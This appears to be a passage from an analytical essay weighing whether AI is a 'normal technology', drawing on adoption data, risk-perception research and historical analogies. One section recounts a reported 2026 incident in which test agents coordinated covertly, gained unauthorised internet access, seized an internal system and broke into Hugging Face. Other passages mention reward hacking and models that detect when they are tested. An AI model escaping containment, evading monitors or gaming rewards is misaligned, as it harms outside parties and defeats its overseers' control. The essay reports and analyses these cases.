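*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, also appeared in April 2025. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, is a forecasting group whose writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, the blogger who had answered Ted Chiang. Later that year the group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of their claims, beginning with the claim that diffusion is slow.

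Alexander and his colleagues think that Narayanan and Kapoor focused on the most cautious users. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can simply ask a chatbot about a treatment plan. They cite one survey in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. They expect the boldest users to determine how quickly AI is adopted. They are most concerned with AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use its own models in research without waiting for the average firm to reorganise.

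Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the AI as Normal Technology guide that such surveys include many mundane uses. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but for some this meant transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The gap between 12 and 76 per cent suggests that the surveys counted different things. Their reply does not address the point about laboratories, where diffusion is hardly an obstacle.

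The group also disputes the idea of a speed limit on learning. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long history of driverless cars may show only that machines have needed far more data than people, and that need could fall. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machines, since teenagers have years of experience in seeing and moving before their first lesson. Both sides expect AI to contribute to AI research gradually, without a single moment of take-off. But change without sudden jumps can still be too fast, just as a continuous slope on Mount Everest can still be too steep to ski down safely.

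Alexander and his colleagues answer the objection that intelligence has no single scale with a 2017 parody, which uses similar reasoning to conclude that no machine could be larger than a person. Size is also hard to define in some cases, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. They also see no reason to place the limit of any skill at the current human level. Forecasting, for instance, improved when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified unusually good forecasters, and again when others found better ways to combine their estimates.

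Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a misunderstanding. They never thought human ability was fixed, and they expect AI tools to improve human forecasters as well. The two camps disagree about whether a person with an AI tool will keep performing at least as well as the tool alone. In chess, a person now adds little to the tool, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess.

The fourth dispute concerns control without alignment. Spam filters and restricted access work well against ordinary criminals, but Alexander and his colleagues compare a superintelligent adversary to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which a good password will not stop. They point out that spy agencies also try to ensure their own employees are loyal, because no security procedure makes it safe to employ an enemy agent. They accept that control is useful while AI remains close to human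 ability, but expect it to fail later.

Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. Alexander and his colleagues reply that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 per cent and a quarter were above 40 per cent. They also cite early March 2020, when some commentators relied on the rarity of pandemics while others extrapolated the growth in Covid-19 cases. They conclude that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if safety were certain. That warning is fair, but a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend on any particular uncertain danger.

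Narayanan and Kapoor decline to say when their forecast might stop applying. The AI Futures Project's last objection is that some preparation should start now even if the forecast holds for another 50 or 100 years, because people already regret that earlier generations did not deal with antibiotic resistance or the cost of housing when it was easier.

### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote the first draft. The article uses "strong AGI" to mean systems that can do virtually everything people can do, matching the quality of top humans but working faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will be a broadly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and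 that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

The two camps' forecasts for the next few years are surprisingly close. Neither expects strong AGI before 2029, and the three AI Futures forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Neither camp would be surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris. Both thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmark tests by 2027 or 2028, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions, whereas no leading model had reached 1 per cent in March. This result supports a forecast that both camps made, so it does little to decide between them.

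Both camps also agree that alignment remains unsolved, so operators should treat every system as possibly misaligned and should not let current AI control critical systems autonomously. They want developers to disclose their safety measures publicly and submit to independent audits, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AI systems rapidly improve its AI without outsiders knowing. On the whole, they expect the spread of AI through the economy to do good.

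The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it would require long experience in the real world, which would slow its development. The AI Futures forecasters expect automated AI research to overcome that limit.

### Adoption, occupations and young workers

If both camps expect a broadly normal economy for now, economic data cannot settle their main disagreement, though it can test the more immediate claims about how quickly AI diffuses and whether it is already transforming work.

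People adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the internet or the personal computer. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that about 40 per cent of American adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product. The internet reached about 20 per cent in two years, and the personal computer did so in three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC cost far more than a chatbot, and that most people used the chatbots infrequently. AI assisted 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. If it makes people 25 per cent more productive in those hours, it raises productivity across the economy by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent.

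The often-repeated figure that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months is even less informative, because it counts people who tried a free product out of curiosity. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. These figures are from 2025 or earlier and usage has grown since, but they show that access to a technology can spread much faster than its use.

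Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals have. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports a Census Bureau survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If that pace continued, the share would reach 60 per cent in a little over six more years. This is only a rough guide, because new technologies seldom spread at a constant rate and the survey counts small and large firms equally. The growth is faster than that of factory electrification, but it's compatible with diffusion over a decade or more.

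In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, a 2025 study for the Budget Lab at Yale, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues compared how much the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how much it changed over similar periods after computers and the internet began to spread. The mix changed only about one percentage point faster than in the internet's early years, and the faster change began before ChatGPT came out. Unemployment and economic growth also looked ordinary in spring 2026. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose work many people expected AI to take over.

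Averages like these can hide losses in a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement, but in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Companies may be giving AI the routine tasks that beginners used to learn from. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom also affected some of the same occupations, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

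The data on firms and occupations fit the normal view and are evidence against the claim that AI has already replaced workers on a large scale. How quickly individuals adopted chatbots fits the AI Futures Project's account better, at least for uses that don't need an employer's permission. The gap for young workers is compatible with both views, because earlier technologies also eliminated particular jobs while total employment grew, and AI systems that could do most entry-level office work would at first produce the same gap. None of these figures measures what happens inside AI laboratories, where the AI Futures Project expects the break to begin.

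### Normal in its economics, abnormal in its risks

A critic can accept all this evidence and still think another question matters more. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the labour market but considers the dangers of AI more important. The journalist Derek Thompson took a similar position in May 2026.

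Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, begins by summarising the thesis generously. New technologies normally create financial bubbles and monopolies. They displace some workers and create other jobs, and they often cause harm for years before regulators catch up, as meatpacking and coal mining did in the United States. They also set off contests between attack and defence, such as lockpicks against locks or computer viruses against antivirus software. But Thompson finds the thesis less convincing about AI's risks. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". AI models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not anticipate, and he thinks this may justify extraordinary regulation, including a ban on releasing some products.

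Narayanan and Kapoor answered the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that they never relied on slow diffusion to prevent misuse. A bank has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before it benefits from AI, but a criminal attacking the bank can use AI immediately. For misuse, the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can prepare.

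They set out three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

1. It is precautionary, which means that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that has occurred.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model, for example, falls on the developer and on legitimate users as well as on criminals.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

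A measure may have only some of the three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary pre-release testing low on this scale and describe export controls on chips as modest. To keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands altogether, a government would have to go much further, licensing models and restricting those that anyone can download. Nuclear controls work to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck and that rivals can match the leading models within months, so controls would have to become steadily stricter to achieve anything.

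Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. When worms began to damage computers across the internet, software companies found and repaired faults more quickly and paid outsiders to report them, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Automated tools that find flaws much faster than unaided people have been free for years, and defenders came to rely on them. The transition was rough, and for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. Biological attacks require materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and better tracking of dangerous materials. These precautions would also help against attackers who do not use AI.

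The best objection to relying on resilience comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of diffusion. Resilience requires thousands of schools, hospitals, power companies and small public agencies to buy new tools, train staff and change how they work. If organisations change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, many of them will be unprepared when attackers obtain a new capability. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that under-defended institutions will be at real risk and that governments have so far done little. They say this is partly because resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between agencies, while restricting an AI company may need only an order from the president.

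Even a short delay could therefore help defenders considerably. Suppose that a new model can find a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and that half of the hospitals still exposed fix it each month. Attackers who get the model at the same time as defenders can choose among 1,000 targets, but if defenders get it three months earlier, only 125 hospitals will still be exposed. Without preparation, however, the hospitals might not fix anything in those three months, and even if they did, attackers would still find the last 125. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that giving defenders more time can help, so on this point they differ from a moderate supporter of restrictions only in degree.

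Resilience may also fail against misaligned AI, because it assumes that defenders can trust their own systems. Alexander and his colleagues object that if the attackers' and the defenders' AI are both misaligned, there is no defence left. This objection depends on systems more autonomous than a tool for finding software flaws, so it raises the question of strong AGI again.

### Engels' pause

Earlier general-purpose technologies were hard on many of the people who lived through their adoption, and AI could be too, even if it turns out to be entirely normal. The best-known example is the British Industrial Revolution, when growth was slow by modern standards and workers received little of it for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI to have drawbacks such as inequality.

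The economic historian Robert Allen calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in 1845. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while wages, adjusted for prices, rose by only 12 per cent. Profits took a growing share of national income because, Allen argues, the new methods of production needed a lot of capital, which was scarce. The owners of capital reinvested much of their profit, and once enough capital had accumulated, wages began to rise with productivity.

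Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by a further 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. If both are set at 100 in 1780, output per worker would have reached about 277 by 1900 and real wages about 250, so wages had still not quite caught up.

Other economic historians dispute how much of the lag was due to technology. Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, found that labour's share of national income changed little. In his account, workers' living standards lagged partly because the prices of what they bought rose relative to the prices of what they produced. That would make technology responsible for less of the lag, though workers would have been no better off.

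Histories of technology often describe periods when wages lag behind output as short-run pain before long-run growth. By Allen's figures, Britain's lasted about 60 years, until about 1840. A child who started work in a cotton mill at ten in 1800 would have been 50 by then.

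## Why a familiar description reassures, and who uses it

People often cite the Industrial Revolution to calm others about AI, even though wages lagged for sixty years during it. One reason is that a familiar name can make a hazard feel smaller before anyone has checked what the older hazard did. This makes such names useful to anyone selling a product or defending a decision.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

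In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why the public feared some technologies that experts considered fairly safe. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a service club and professional risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so an item with a score of 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the least risky one.

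The experts' scores closely followed estimates of annual deaths from each item, while the public's scores followed them only loosely. The students and League members ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, but the experts thought it much less risky.

To find out what else mattered, the researchers had participants rate every item on nine characteristics, such as whether people faced the risk voluntarily, could control it and were familiar with it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying such correlations, and found two. *Perception of risk*, Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, made them widely known as "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Hazards rate high on dread if they seem catastrophic, deadly and beyond control, and high on unknown risk if they are new, invisible, poorly understood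 or slow to show their effects.

Attitudes to radiation illustrate both. Participants rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scale for every undesirable characteristic. They saw X-rays as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreaded, and judged them less risky. The experts worried more about X-rays than the public did, so familiarity may have made the public too relaxed about them.

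Calling ChatGPT "a calculator for words", as Sam Altman did, could make its risks seem less unknown, because it presents a new and poorly understood system as a version of something most people have owned. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* lists uncertainty among the factors that increase fear, and uses it to explain the widespread fear of new technologies. A familiar name reduces the feeling of uncertainty even if nobody has answered the open questions about the system.

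Slovic's results also suggest that familiarity alone has limited power to reassure. Ratings of dread and deadliness, together with participants' own estimates of deaths, predicted the League members' and students' judgements of risk almost perfectly, which left little for novelty to explain. Comparing AI to a calculator probably reassures people mainly because they don't dread calculators. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons also puts it in a familiar category, but makes it more frightening.

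### From a strange thing to a known category

In *The Phenomenon of Social Representations* (1984), the social psychologist Serge Moscovici argued that people feel threatened by what they cannot classify. They make it familiar by "anchoring" it, which means assimilating it to a category they already have. (Psychologists also use "anchoring" for an unrelated bias, in which an arbitrary number skews later estimates.) He cited Denise Jodelet's research in a part of rural France where families took in psychiatric patients as lodgers. The villagers compared the patients to tramps and other figures they already knew.

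Anchoring begins when someone compares the new thing with a typical member of a familiar category. People then pay more attention to the features that match than to those that don't. They also take from the category expectations about how the thing will behave and what to do about it. Having a response available may reassure them more than the likeness itself. For instance, a teacher who accepts the comparison between AI and calculators already knows one response, supervised tests.

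*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which examines how people make sense of AI, suggests that how people perceived the first AI systems may limit how they see later ones. For example, someone who first knew AI as a program that answers questions may expect much the same of a system that works unattended for days.

*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 responses from Americans about the metaphors they use for AI, and found that their metaphors were related to how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. A kinder metaphor may increase trust, but people who already trust AI may also choose kinder metaphors.

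Feeling calmer after hearing that AI resembles a calculator is not evidence that it does. It is not evidence against the comparison either, since an accurate comparison with a mild hazard should calm people. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's view that common terms for AI, such as "our creation" and "agent", are not strictly right or wrong. Which term suits depends on the aspect of the technology a policymaker wants to regulate, and Maas thinks the choice could determine the form that regulation takes. A comparison can still be wrong about the aspect it was chosen to explain. The calculator comparison, for example, is about coping with homework, so evidence about homework can count against it.

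### Experiments on wording and content

Recent experiments show that reading about AI can change people's views of it, but they offer much less evidence that wording alone does.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They surveyed Americans before and after a reading task between January and May 2026, and analysed 815 responses. Four groups read explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems, with the same content written either in humanlike terms, such as "how they think", or in more mechanical terms. A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

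The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, confidence in safety testing and beliefs about who is responsible for harm. They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of humanlike wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the remaining one.

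Participants who read the warnings became less positive about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Their views on whether AI would replace workers hardly changed, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about loss of control did. A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence for a change is, not how large the change is.

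An earlier American survey experiment, from May 2024, did measure the size of the shift. Researchers gave more than 3,000 people a brief definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article about its benefits, and others read a similar article about its risks. The benefits article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on matters such as jobs and health care by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and the risks article lowered them by 0.8. The risks article also increased support for federal regulation by about 0.2 points, but the benefits article did not measurably reduce it.

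*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Those who read that AI could help the environment became more optimistic about its environmental impact, more willing to subsidise AI and less supportive of regulation.

Familiar hazards can also worry people more than unprecedented ones. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about threats to humanity's existence, and reading about catastrophe did not reduce that concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on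 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more effectively than warnings about extinction. The researchers in this second study work for campaign and policy organisations that want more public engagement with AI governance, so they have an interest in finding effective messages. Their explanation, that people can more easily imagine losing a job than the end of humanity, is still plausible.

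These experiments are only weak evidence about deflationary arguments. The texts about risks and benefits gave readers different information, so they do not isolate the effect of a description. Hou and colleagues did isolate wording, but they compared humanlike with mechanical language rather than descriptions of AI as an old hazard with descriptions of it as a new one. A better test would give everyone the same account of an AI failure, call it a familiar software fault for half the readers and an unprecedented event for the others, and then ask what the government should do. It would also need to follow readers over time, because a comparison people hear every week for years might influence them more than one they read once.

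### New to investors, old to regulators

People with a stake in AI choose their words without waiting for such evidence. Some organisations test how different descriptions affect people. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 Americans on metaphors and other ways to present AI's social consequences. Others use whichever description suits the audience.

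The anthropologist Steve Rayner called one version of this habit "the novelty trap" in a 2004 article. Promoters call a technology revolutionary when they want money and enthusiasm. When regulators or the public begin to ask about risks, the same promoters call it a small extension of what people have always done, as supporters of genetically modified crops did by pointing to traditional plant breeding. The trap is that the audience remembers the first description, so the reassurance sounds dishonest even if it is true.

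A promoter who tells investors that a technology is new and regulators that it is familiar is inconsistent only if both claims are about the same feature. The maker of an electric car, for example, can honestly tell investors that its battery is new and tell a safety regulator that the car poses the same kinds of risk to pedestrians as older cars.

Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published an essay in 2023 that presented alarm about AI as the latest in a long series of moral panics. The same essay called AI possibly the most important thing civilisation had ever created. He could reply that important inventions are the ones that set off panics, but then he could not use earlier, less important inventions to show that AI is safe.

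OpenAI fits the pattern less neatly. In February 2023, a month after his calculator comparison, Altman wrote that the transition to superintelligence might be the most important project in human history, though the two remarks were about different systems. That May he asked the United States Senate to require licences for the most powerful models, which Rayner's promoter would not do. But in 2022, according to documents *Time* obtained, the company had told European officials that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. That argument, which would have spared the model itself some of the strictest rules, was about who should bear responsibility for risky uses rather than whether the technology was old.

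Copyright law gives AI companies a reason to describe their technology as both familiar and new. They compare training a model on books to a person learning from reading, which nobody needs permission to do. American law also favours uses that are "transformative", meaning they add something new. In June 2025 a federal judge accepted both points in a case against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He compared the training to reading by an aspiring writer and called the technology one of the most transformative that many people would see in their lifetimes. He still let claims about pirated copies go forward. The two descriptions are compatible, because the learning can be familiar while the product is new, and a company can benefit from both in the same dispute.

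Critics also accuse the industry of exaggerating novelty for profit. Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* (2026) recalls the excitement in 2001 about the Segway scooter, then a secret invention code-named "Ginger". Steve Jobs said it would be "as big a deal as the PC", but it sold poorly. The article argues that self-styled visionaries and their investors have promoted AI in much the same way, by selling a future from which they would profit.

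In his October 2025 essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accused some people of spending huge sums to mislead the public into believing that AI is only a tool for use in the economy. He called it "a real and mysterious creature." He recalled lying awake as a child, afraid of shapes in his bedroom that turned out to be things like clothes on a chair. With AI, he argued, people turn on the light and find that the creatures are real.

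Some of Clark's evidence came from his own work at OpenAI, where in 2016 he and his colleagues trained a program to play a boat-racing game and it learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. He also pointed out that newer systems showed signs of recognising when researchers were testing them, and had begun to help build their successors. This evidence supports his claim that developers cannot fully predict what they build. It offers less support for the word "creature", since the racing program was simple and nobody would call it alive.

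David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into accepting rules that would suit it. Clark and Sacks each accused the other side of describing AI in a way that served its own interests. Both may have been right, but that does not show which description is accurate. Anthropic sells AI systems whether they are tools or creatures, and firms that dislike regulation would say that AI is only a tool whether or not that was true.

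### One break-in, two descriptions

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with their usual safeguards reduced. The testers meant the agents to work in isolation, but the agents communicated with one another, gained internet access and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to Avcioglu (2026), who summarised the company's technical report for the Anadolu news agency.

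The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saw a new kind of collective agency in AI agents at OpenAI. His widely read post, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, described three secret AI civilisations that arose there one after another. In his account, agents formed a conspiracy, felt frustration and sacrificed themselves for the group. He compared two of the coordinating agents to Philip II of Macedon and Alexander the Great. When critics objected that his description was too human, he replied that the behaviour was "difficult to make sense of" without words for intention and collaboration.

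The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected that Patel's story distracted readers from OpenAI's own failures. The company had noticed warning signs months earlier but had not acted on them. "The danger is real, but the failures were human," she wrote. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted similar criticism by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth argued that agents are neither conscious nor alive, and that treating them as if they were distracts from lax testing, obscures the reasons for their behaviour and encourages demands for AI rights.

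Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, compared OpenAI to a toy maker that had not realised a child could choke on its product. In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he defended removing the models' safety controls for a test of this kind. But he blamed the badly designed test environment, and said "incompetence and negligence" came to mind.

The fullest case for negligence comes from Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They used the company's own disclosures to reconstruct 64 days of decisions:

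- On 26 May, staff noticed agents posting messages to one another and using the internet without permission. They did not stop the tests.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff advised that there was no need to stop.
- On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, a few days before the break-in.
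- On 20 July, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. It found the last active copy on 29 July.

The two camps agree on much of this and often differ only in how they describe it. The table separates some of their claims.

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part | The logs |
| Nobody told the agents to coordinate | The logs and the testers' instructions |
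| Staff saw warnings and continued | OpenAI's internal records |
| The agents formed a "civilization" | A definition of the word, since nobody disputes that they exchanged messages |
| The agents "wanted" to succeed | The logs, if "wanted" means that they kept trying; evidence of consciousness, if it means a feeling |
| OpenAI was negligent | A legal judgement about what the staff knew and should have done |

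At least one disagreement is factual. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) writes that the agents coordinated because they had instructions to do so. According to Avcioglu's summary, OpenAI reported that the agents used an unauthorised message board and coordinated without human direction. Kaplan, who like Higgins is not inclined to see a rebellion, also said that the agents were not meant to be able to communicate. The published accounts count against Higgins on this point, though they depend heavily on what OpenAI chose to disclose. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour but did not assess the company's safeguards.

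Other disagreements are about wording, and deflationary wording can mislead too. Seth wrote that agents do what their code tells them to do, just as water runs downhill. But no programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. The behaviour came from a trained model, and its developers can't tell what it is likely to do by reading its code, as they could with an ordinary program. Kaplan stressed that the thousand agents were really one program running many times. That is a fair way to count them, but it doesn't make the group less capable, and copies of one model are likely to share its faults.

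Patel's defence is strongest where words such as "goal" help to predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour "the intentional stance". A person playing against a chess program does well to assume it is trying to win, whatever is happening inside it. An engineer who assumes blocked agents will look for another route will build a better barrier than one who expects them to stop. Saying that the agents were giddy or brave adds nothing to that prediction. Patel's critics therefore have a stronger case about emotions than about goals.

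Whether his language distracts people from OpenAI's failures can be tested. Hou and colleagues found evidence that humanlike wording does not substantially change how much responsibility people assign to developers. However, their participants read neutral explanations rather than a dramatic account of a particular failure. People who read the warnings about catastrophe later used more humanlike language in their own writing, so alarm may lead to humanlike language as well as humanlike language leading to alarm.

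Critics of OpenAI also disagree about how claims of novelty help the company. Higgins thinks they work as advertising. He cites an OpenAI employee who called the incident "a watershed moment for computer security" in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference. Nguyen and colleagues fear that such claims will work as an excuse, because a company can tell investigators that nobody could have anticipated such a strange event. The same claim could serve both purposes. Neither argument shows that OpenAI's staff were insincere, and Higgins himself reports that the speaker stressed the limits on what agents can do.

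Negligence depends largely on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so surprise becomes a weaker excuse as staff see more incidents. They might have pleaded surprise in May, when they first saw agents communicating. By 7 July, when the tests resumed, they had seen unauthorised communication, unauthorised internet access and the takeover of an internal system. After watching this behaviour for six weeks, they could have foreseen it even if it was new to everyone else.

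Treating the agents as unpredictable doesn't have to protect the company either. Under common law, the keeper of a wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does, even if they took every reasonable care. The rule is strict because an animal such as a tiger can act on its own. Legislators could apply the same reasoning to AI agents without deciding whether the agents are conscious.

An incident can therefore involve both negligence and a new kind of problem, and an investigation that considers only one may miss something important. Investigators who look only at the agents may overlook management's responsibility for a series of decisions. If they look only at management, they will ask why staff ignored the alerts, but perhaps not whether a careful company could have contained the agents. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI did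 eventually shut them down, which supports that claim, but stopping this group after nine weeks is weak evidence that companies can contain more capable ones.

The negligence argument is deflationary in form, because it treats a new hazard as the old one of a company ignoring its alarms, but its proponents use it to demand action rather than to reassure. Nguyen and colleagues want the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and the Senate to hold OpenAI to account. For them, the familiar description makes the problem punishable under existing law. Lawyers have no settled way to question a civilisation, but they know how to establish who received an alert and who decided to continue.

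OpenAI's promised changes are also conventional. Avcioglu lists stricter network restrictions, more isolated test environments, stronger access controls and better monitoring. If these prevent similar break-ins as the models improve, that will support the view that OpenAI had failed to use ordinary safeguards that would have been enough. If agents get past them even when staff respond promptly to every alert, negligence will no longer be enough to explain the break-ins.

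## How such arguments fared for earlier technologies

People have often had to judge whether ordinary precautions are enough for a new hazard, as they did with the atomic bomb, genetically modified crops, Covid-19, and mirror life (a hypothetical kind of bacterium). Covid-19 is not a technology, but people argued about it in the same way. In each case someone compared the new hazard to an old one that society had learned to live with, and the comparison relied on a safeguard that had made the old one tolerable. These four cases can illustrate how such arguments succeed or fail, but not how often, because they are not a random sample.

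### The atomic bomb as a large air raid

Alexander de Seversky, an aircraft designer and well-known campaigner for air power, toured Hiroshima and Nagasaki for the American Secretary of War in the autumn of 1945. Time reported his conclusion that the atomic bomb was just another bomb. He said in an interview with Graham (1945), in *De Seversky Claims Power Of Bombs Overemphasized*, that the American people "should come down to earth". In February 1946 he spent a day before a Senate committee defending his claim that 200 B-29 bombers with ordinary bombs could have done as much damage to either city as the atomic bomb did.

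A group of professors at the University of Chicago had ridiculed de Seversky's estimate of how many B-29s it would have taken to match the atomic bombs, and a general involved in the atomic attacks put the number for Hiroshima at 730. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study, then largely confirmed de Seversky's estimate. It calculated that matching the damage and casualties would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of bombs at Hiroshima, and 125 B-29s at Nagasaki. The results of ordinary raids support a similar figure. According to the Survey, 1,595 sorties over ten days in March 1945 destroyed 31 square miles of four Japanese cities. At that rate, destroying the 4.7 square miles lost at Hiroshima would have taken about 240 sorties.

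In *Air Power*, De Seversky (1950) also corrected some popular errors about the atomic bomb. Concrete buildings near the centre of the explosion were still standing, trams were running again within two days, and fire killed far more people than radiation did. But he went too far when he told reporters that the bomb would have done no more damage to a steel-and-concrete American city than ten tons of TNT, though in the book he quoted with approval an official estimate that one atomic bomb equalled 167 ten-ton bombs.

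He thought air defence could keep the threat from the atomic bomb tolerable. The bomb was "simply another explosive", he argued, and was useless unless it could be delivered. A country that controlled its own skies could stop atomic bombers as it stopped ordinary ones, and a country that lost control could be destroyed with atomic or ordinary bombs. He thought this was a reason to avoid complacency as well as panic, since a stock of atomic bombs would not protect a country with a weak air force.

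In *The Absolute Weapon*, Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) took the opposite view of the bomb, although *Time* reported that they too wanted "to clear away the hysteria". Bernard Brodie, a naval historian at Yale, edited the book and wrote its military chapters. He complained that certain air force officers were trying to "deflate" the bomb by comparing it with two days of routine raids. He accepted that some 500 ordinary sorties could have destroyed Hiroshima, but pointed out that the same 500 planes carrying atomic bombs could destroy 500 such cities in the same time.

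The comparison of damage also left out the reason air defence had worked. No defence had ever stopped every bomber or missile, but cities could absorb the damage from those that got through. About 2,300 German V-1 flying bombs hit London over 80 days, and the city kept functioning because each did limited damage. On London's best day against them, 28 August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England, and only four reached the city. If those four had been atomic bombs, the result would have been a catastrophe, even though the defenders had stopped 96 per cent of the attack.

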